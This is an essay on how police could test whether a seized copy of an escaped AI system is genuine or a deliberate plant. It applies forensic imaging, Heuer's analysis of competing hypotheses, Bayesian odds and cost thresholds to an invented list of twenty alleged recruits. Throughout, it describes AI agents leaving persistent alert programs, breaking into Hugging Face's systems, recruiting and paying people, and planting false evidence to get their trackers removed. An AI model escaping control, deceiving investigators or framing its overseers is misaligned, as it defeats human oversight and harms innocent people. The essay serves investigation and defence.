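The agents had also left small programs that messaged the board when a process, ideally the scorer, read a particular file. Some of these programs still worked after the agent that wrote them had finished. A seized server could hold similar programs that alert the live system or delete its notes when somebody opens a file.

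The police should therefore disconnect the server from the network and make an exact image of its disks before running anything on it. They should calculate the image's hash, seal the original and work only on duplicates. If the server is running when they arrive, they should save its working memory before turning it off, because that memory may include the text the agent was processing and the keys to encrypted files.

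They also need a chain of custody, a written record of who held the evidence and when. Together with the hash, it can show that nobody altered the image after the police made it, but not that the files were genuine before the raid. These are ordinary precautions with seized computers, and applying them to an AI copy is an inference.

The police need records that other people kept to check what happened before the raid. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its analysis. Hugging Face also said it cut off the agents on 13 July, and METR found that the transcripts supported this date. A match between a victim's records and an attacker's is much better evidence than a match between two files on the attacker's machine.

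As with Heuer's litmus test, though, the trusted source has to be reliable. The agents had broken deep into Hugging Face's systems and may have been able to alter its records. Logs from a hosting or telephone company that the system had never broken into would be safer.

Under published proposals for investigating AI incidents, developers would keep more records. Ezell and colleagues want complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with times and session identifiers. They also want a log of changes to each new version, including its training data and methods. For each tool, they want a record of what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

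According to The Decoder, METR's July 2026 proposal would also let investigators run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it got the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but could not run the main model.

These proposals depend on a developer's cooperation, whereas a fugitive system can keep or destroy any of its logs. The developer may still have records from before the escape, and the police should ask it to preserve them immediately. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a developer with a similar policy did not notice an escape in the spring, its ordinary logs from the system's last weeks there could be gone long before an autumn raid.

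## How should investigators check the copy's leads and reach a verdict?

The police can check the twenty names in the invented case against records that neither the copy nor the live system controls. Banks keep records of payments, phone companies of calls, and airlines of flights, and employers often record who entered a building. Checking these records is slower than questioning the copy, but it can show whether a named person did something to help the live system. The results also help the police decide whether the copy is genuine.

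### Checking a name without the copy

Suppose that, according to the notes, an engineer received $4,000 on 3 June and plugged a small device into a work computer two days later. The police can ask her bank about the payment, ask her employer for the door and network records, and look for the device. They should get these records directly from the bank and the employer, because somebody could have forged a bank statement saved on the seized server.

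An accurate record can still mislead investigators. The live system could send $4,000 to an innocent engineer, and her bank would hold a true record of the payment. The system could also email her or rent a server in her name. Her own actions, such as passing the money on to the account named in the notes, are much better evidence. The device would be better still if investigators could trace its serial number to a shop whose camera had filmed her buying it.

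The police also need to know how often the same checks would make an innocent person look guilty. They could mix the twenty names with forty others from the same workplaces and give all sixty to investigators who don't know which names came from the copy. If eight of the twenty and sixteen of the forty had unexplained payments, the payments would be no evidence against anyone on the list. This comparison intrudes on forty people nobody suspects, so it suits door records better than private messages.

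### Which confirmed leads count

Suppose the police confirm that five of the twenty people are recruits. How strongly this suggests that the copy is genuine depends on what the police already knew and what the live system lost.

If the police had already identified a recruit and the live system had that information, his name on the copy's list is only weak evidence that the copy is genuine. A planted list would also include him, because naming him tells the police nothing new and makes the list more believable.

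He is much more useful if the live system doesn't know the police have found him. If a genuine, current list would include such a person 90% of the time, but a planted list only 40% of the time because the system would try to protect him, then a planted list is six times as likely to omit him (0.6 ÷ 0.1). A stale backup would also omit a recent recruit, so the police should use somebody who joined well before the last entries in the notes.

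Some leads are new to the police, but the live system loses almost nothing by giving them up. The notes might reveal a recruit who stopped helping in the spring, or a bank account holding $12. Such leads are an easy way to gain trust, like the truthful answers to minor questions in Sobel's model.

A new lead that harms the live system is stronger evidence that the copy is genuine. For example, the notes might identify a woman who is still running six of the system's servers, and the police might then shut them all down. If a genuine copy would contain a lead like this 60% of the time and a plant 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a plant is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 1/3, so finding the lead makes a plant less likely. It can't rule out a plant, because a system might give up six servers to protect something it valued more.

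To judge how much the live system lost in the raid, the police have to look at that system's activity. They can check whether it had moved its work off the servers shortly before the raid, and whether it became less active after they shut the servers down. A system could stage a drop in activity, but it would have to stop some of its own work.

### Writing predictions down first

Before checking the remaining names, the police should write down what they expect to find if the copy is a plant and what result would count against its being one. They should date the note and give it to someone outside the investigation. Otherwise they could easily repeat the mistake of Golitsyn, whose forecasts about Nosenko fitted almost any outcome.

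If the copy is a plant, its valuable-looking leads should end at expendable people or accounts. The money trail from a recruit, for example, might end at a courier who knows nothing or at an empty account. This is a poor test on its own, because careful criminals also use couriers and a genuine copy's leads might end the same way. The test is better if investigators also check when the accounts and servers at the ends of the trails were in use. A plant's would tend to have closed shortly before the raid, while some of a genuine copy's should still have been in use that night.

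The false names should also share a direction. For example, they might mostly be people who could harm the live system. Suppose the police note in advance that five of the twenty work on tracking it down. Six names then turn out to be false, and they include four of those five people. If the errors had fallen at random, the chance of the six including at least four of the five would be

(5 × 105 + 1 × 15) ÷ 38,760 ≈ 0.014

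or about 1.4%. The bottom number is the number of ways to choose six names from twenty, and the top is the number of those choices that include four or five of the trackers.

This figure holds only if the police chose the feature before looking at the six false names. If they looked first and then tried 50 unrelated features, such as home town or university, each with a 1.4% chance of a match this strong, they would have about an even chance of finding at least one match. The pattern may also have an innocent explanation. A system on the run would probably keep notes on the people hunting it, and file damage could mix those notes into the list of recruits.

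The police should also write down what errors they would expect under the other explanations. If the copy is a stale backup, for example, the list should be right up to a certain date and wrong after it.

### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

The Nosenko dispute was one of the reasons Heuer built a method for weighing explanations like these against one another. According to CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, he first found Bagley's "Thousand Pager" persuasive, but Solie's defence of Nosenko later won him over. He came to think that both men had argued like lawyers, picking the evidence that suited them.

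His answer was the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the US and British governments both recommend to analysts. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, sets out eight steps, which the police could follow like this:

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds. Here there are four: a plant, a stale backup, a model that makes up names, and a genuine, current copy.
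2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and set aside evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Go down each column and try to reject that explanation. The likeliest one is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour.
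6. Ask whether the conclusion depends on a few items, and whether those could be wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the less likely ones.
8. Write down what future events would change the conclusion.

The third step differs most from how people normally reason. An investigator who suspects a plant will count some true names on the list in favour of his theory. In the table he also has to ask how well true names fit a stale backup or a genuine copy. They fit those explanations too, so they hardly help him choose. Heuer compares this kind of evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness he has.

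Heuer also suggests rating each item of evidence by how easily someone could have faked it. The notes on the seized server would get the worst rating, and film of the engineer buying the device would get one of the best.

Heuer warns against ruling out deception merely because nobody has found evidence of it, since a good deception leaves little evidence. In 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no sign that India was about to test nuclear weapons, but India then tested them. Heuer argued, with the benefit of hindsight, that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) would have made analysts consider whether India was hiding its preparations.

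Investigators who take this warning too far end up assuming a master plot again. As a safeguard, Heuer allows them to reject deception after a systematic search has found no evidence of it. But as with METR's search for false log entries, finding nothing means little if the search would probably have missed a plant.

### Does the method improve judgment?

Heuer called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but experiments have mostly failed to show that it works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes an early exception, a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. The CIA's tribute to Heuer says that an analyst who had just learned the method used it to expose a Libyan deception about a fire at a chemical weapons plant. But the tribute's writer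 taught the course with Heuer and relied largely on memory, and one success doesn't show how the analyst would have done without ACH.

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises one of the later, larger trials, in which 50 intelligence analysts weighed four explanations against twelve pieces of evidence. The half trained in ACH were no more accurate than the others and reasoned less consistently. This counts less against ACH than it might, because 80% of the untrained analysts drew up a table like the one used in ACH anyway, and most of the trained ones ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each explanation.

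Maegherman, Ask and colleagues' *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* also found no benefit from ACH. In the test, 191 law students read about a suspect in a criminal case and chose questions to investigate. Some had learned about ACH, and the rest had only read about bias in general. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to correct, and only about a third of the ACH group used the table.

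Evidence in real investigations is often unreliable, but earlier experiments had left this out. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with informants of varying reliability. The group using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than a group with no method. Its members also tended to treat neutral evidence as if it favoured one of the two explanations.

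Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment, more relevant to a seized copy, in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. People made this mistake even more often when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Police would make the same mistake if they entered the answers of ten duplicates in ten separate rows.

The newest trial tested judgments of a witness's credibility, which is closer to judging a copy. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 mock expert witnesses a child abuse case. They told some that the defence had hired them and others that the prosecution side or the court had. Half of the participants used ACH. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), a critical review of the method, reports that ACH made no significant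 difference to their credibility ratings or their choice of evidence. The same review describes a 2025 experiment in which ACH made law students more confident in their judgments of guilt without any sign that those judgments had improved, an effect that would be dangerous if the police were about to arrest twenty people.

Despite these results, Keatley's *Prioritizing patterns in evidence* (2025) recommends ACH for criminal investigations and applies it to a real homicide. The method may still be useful as a record, since it shows colleagues exactly where they disagree. But the police shouldn't treat the verdict as more reliable because they used ACH.

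Listing the explanations down the side of the table instead of across the top may help. Dhami and colleagues tested 161 students and staff at a British university and found that this layout reduced the tendency to rely only on supporting evidence, while Heuer's layout did not. This is a single study of simple problems with two explanations each, but the change takes no extra work.

### A version with probabilities

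Heuer mentions that investigators can replace the marks in the table with probabilities. For each cell, they estimate how likely that evidence would be if the explanation were true. The table below uses invented figures and lists the four explanations down the side.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Duplicates all give the same names | First four names checked are real recruits | A recruit from last month is missing | Final probability |
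|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 5% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Stale backup | 35% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Model making up names | 10% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Under 1% |
| Genuine, current copy | 50% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 14% |

The police calculate the final column by multiplying the figures in each row, including the starting probability, and dividing each product by the sum of the four products. This assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent of each other under any given explanation.

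Under Heuer's original rule, an investigator would count the very low figures against each explanation. There are two against the model making up names, one against the genuine copy, and none against the plant or the stale backup, so the last two would tie. Yet the stale backup is seven times as likely as the plant, because it was seven times as likely to begin with. Dhami et al. (2019) make the same criticism, that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, when the explanations start out far from equally likely.

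In the table, the true names favour a plant over a stale backup, but the missing recruit favours a stale backup by the same amount, so the odds between the two don't change. The police could next check who the false names belong to, which might distinguish the two. Suppose they find the pattern they predicted, with four of the five trackers among the false names, and this is 20 times as likely with a plant as with any other explanation. The probability of a plant then rises from 11% to about 71%.

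### How far should three good leads move the verdict?

To keep the probabilities easy to follow, the rest of this example considers only two possibilities, a plant and a genuine copy. "Genuine" here means any copy that isn't a plant, including a stale one. All the figures are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 seized copies, 50, or 5%, are plants. A tampering test detects 80% of plants and wrongly flags 10% of genuine copies, so it flags 40 plants and 95 genuine copies. If the police's copy is one of the 135 flagged, the chance that it is a plant is 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%. People who hear that the test catches 80% of plants may well expect a much higher figure because they forget that genuine copies far outnumber plants.

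Counting cases like this seems to help people reason more consistently. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two explanations and then said which was correct. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had rated as more likely. After brief training with diagrams that break a problem into counts, 83% did.

The police then confirm three new leads, each of which cost the live system something and has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. They can combine them most easily using odds, which are the chance of a plant divided by the chance of a genuine copy. After the tampering test, the odds are 40 ÷ 95, or about 0.42. If the three leads are independent, the odds become

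0.42 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.016

which is a probability of about 1.5%. But if the leads really amount to one piece of evidence, the police can count the ratio only once:

0.42 × 1/3 ≈ 0.14

which is a probability of about 12%, roughly eight times as high.

Suppose all three recruits worked on the same project and the live system had decided to abandon it. The system gave up all three in one decision, so the second recruit adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Three recruits who did unrelated jobs for the system, in different countries and for different accounts, would be closer to independent evidence. Most real cases probably fall in between, and the police should report the range instead of choosing the lower figure.

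The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. After a positive tampering test, the chance of a plant would be about 7% if the police had initially put it at 1%, and about 67% if they had put it at 20%. Nobody has the data to choose between these starting points. The test's error rates are uncertain too, because researchers have measured them on models they altered themselves.

### One verdict on the copy, another on each name

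The police need a verdict on each person the copy names as well as on the copy itself, because a plant needs some true names to be believable and a genuine copy can contain false ones. Many intelligence services already work this way. The widely used Admiralty system, which Karvetski and Mandel describe, grades the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of each piece of information.

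Suppose the list has 20 names, and 30% of the names in a plant are false, as in the invented case, while 10% of the names in a genuine copy are. If the police arrested everyone on the list because they were certain the copy was genuine, they would arrest two innocent people on average. If they threw the list away because they were certain it was a plant, they would ignore fourteen real recruits.

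The risk is also uneven. In a plant, a name is much more likely to be false if it belongs to somebody the live system wants out of the way. Say that 80% of the names of people tracking the system would be false in a plant, and 10% in a genuine copy. Just after the tampering test, when the chance of a plant is about 30%, the probability that a named tracker is innocent is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

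The police can then check her payments and movements. Suppose these checks would find good evidence against 80% of real recruits and 5% of innocent people. If the police find such evidence, the probability that she is a recruit rises from 69% to about 97%. If they find none, it falls to about 32%. Strong evidence from her bank and her employer would still count against her even if the police later proved that the copy was a plant.

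### The cost of each mistake

Accusing an innocent engineer harms her and may help the live system by removing someone who could find it. The CIA's hunt for a traitor permanently damaged the careers of several innocent officers, even though an opponent may not have singled them out. Believing a false source can have much larger consequences. Karvetski and Mandel recall that significant evidence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq came from an informant codenamed Curveball, who had made up his claims about biological weapons.

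Leaving real recruits in place is also risky. They could keep renting servers for the live system, move its money or give it access to their employers' computers. If the system can hurt people, a few weeks of this might do more harm than several wrongful arrests.

The police can compare these costs for each action they might take. An action is worthwhile if

p > H ÷ (H + B)

where p is the probability that the person is a recruit, H is the harm of the action if she is innocent, and B is the benefit if she is guilty. With invented costs, the thresholds might be:

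| Action | Harm divided by benefit | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask companies to preserve her records | 1/19 | 5% |
| Watch her discreetly | 1/4 | 20% |
| Search her home and devices | 3 | 75% |
| Arrest her | 19 | 95% |

At 69%, the police would watch the engineer but not search her home. At 97% they could arrest her, and at 32% they would keep watching or wait for more records. The law also limits what the police can do, and a court would usually want evidence about the engineer herself, whatever the probability.

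This approach also makes planting a copy less attractive, provided the live system knows the police use it. The system gains most if the police arrest people based on the list alone. If they always look for outside evidence first, a false name is less likely to get anybody arrested.

Delay lets real recruits get away, since the live system can warn fourteen people faster than the police can get fourteen sets of bank records. If 10% of the remaining recruits disappeared each day, about seven of the fourteen would be gone after a week. If watching them all from the first night cut the rate to 3% a day, the police would lose about three in the same week.

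The police should therefore take the mild steps against all twenty people within hours of the raid, and do the slower checks during the surveillance. They may have to arrest somebody early if she is about to leave the country or destroy evidence, or if waiting would put lives at risk. This raises the chance of arresting an innocent person, so they should be ready to release her quickly if the records don't support the accusation.

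The engineers who are tracking the system need to be treated differently, because suspending them, though it seems a mild precaution, may be exactly what a plant is meant to achieve. Their employer could instead have a colleague who is not on the list approve every change they make. This would slow the work without stopping it, and would make it harder for a real recruit among them to sabotage it.
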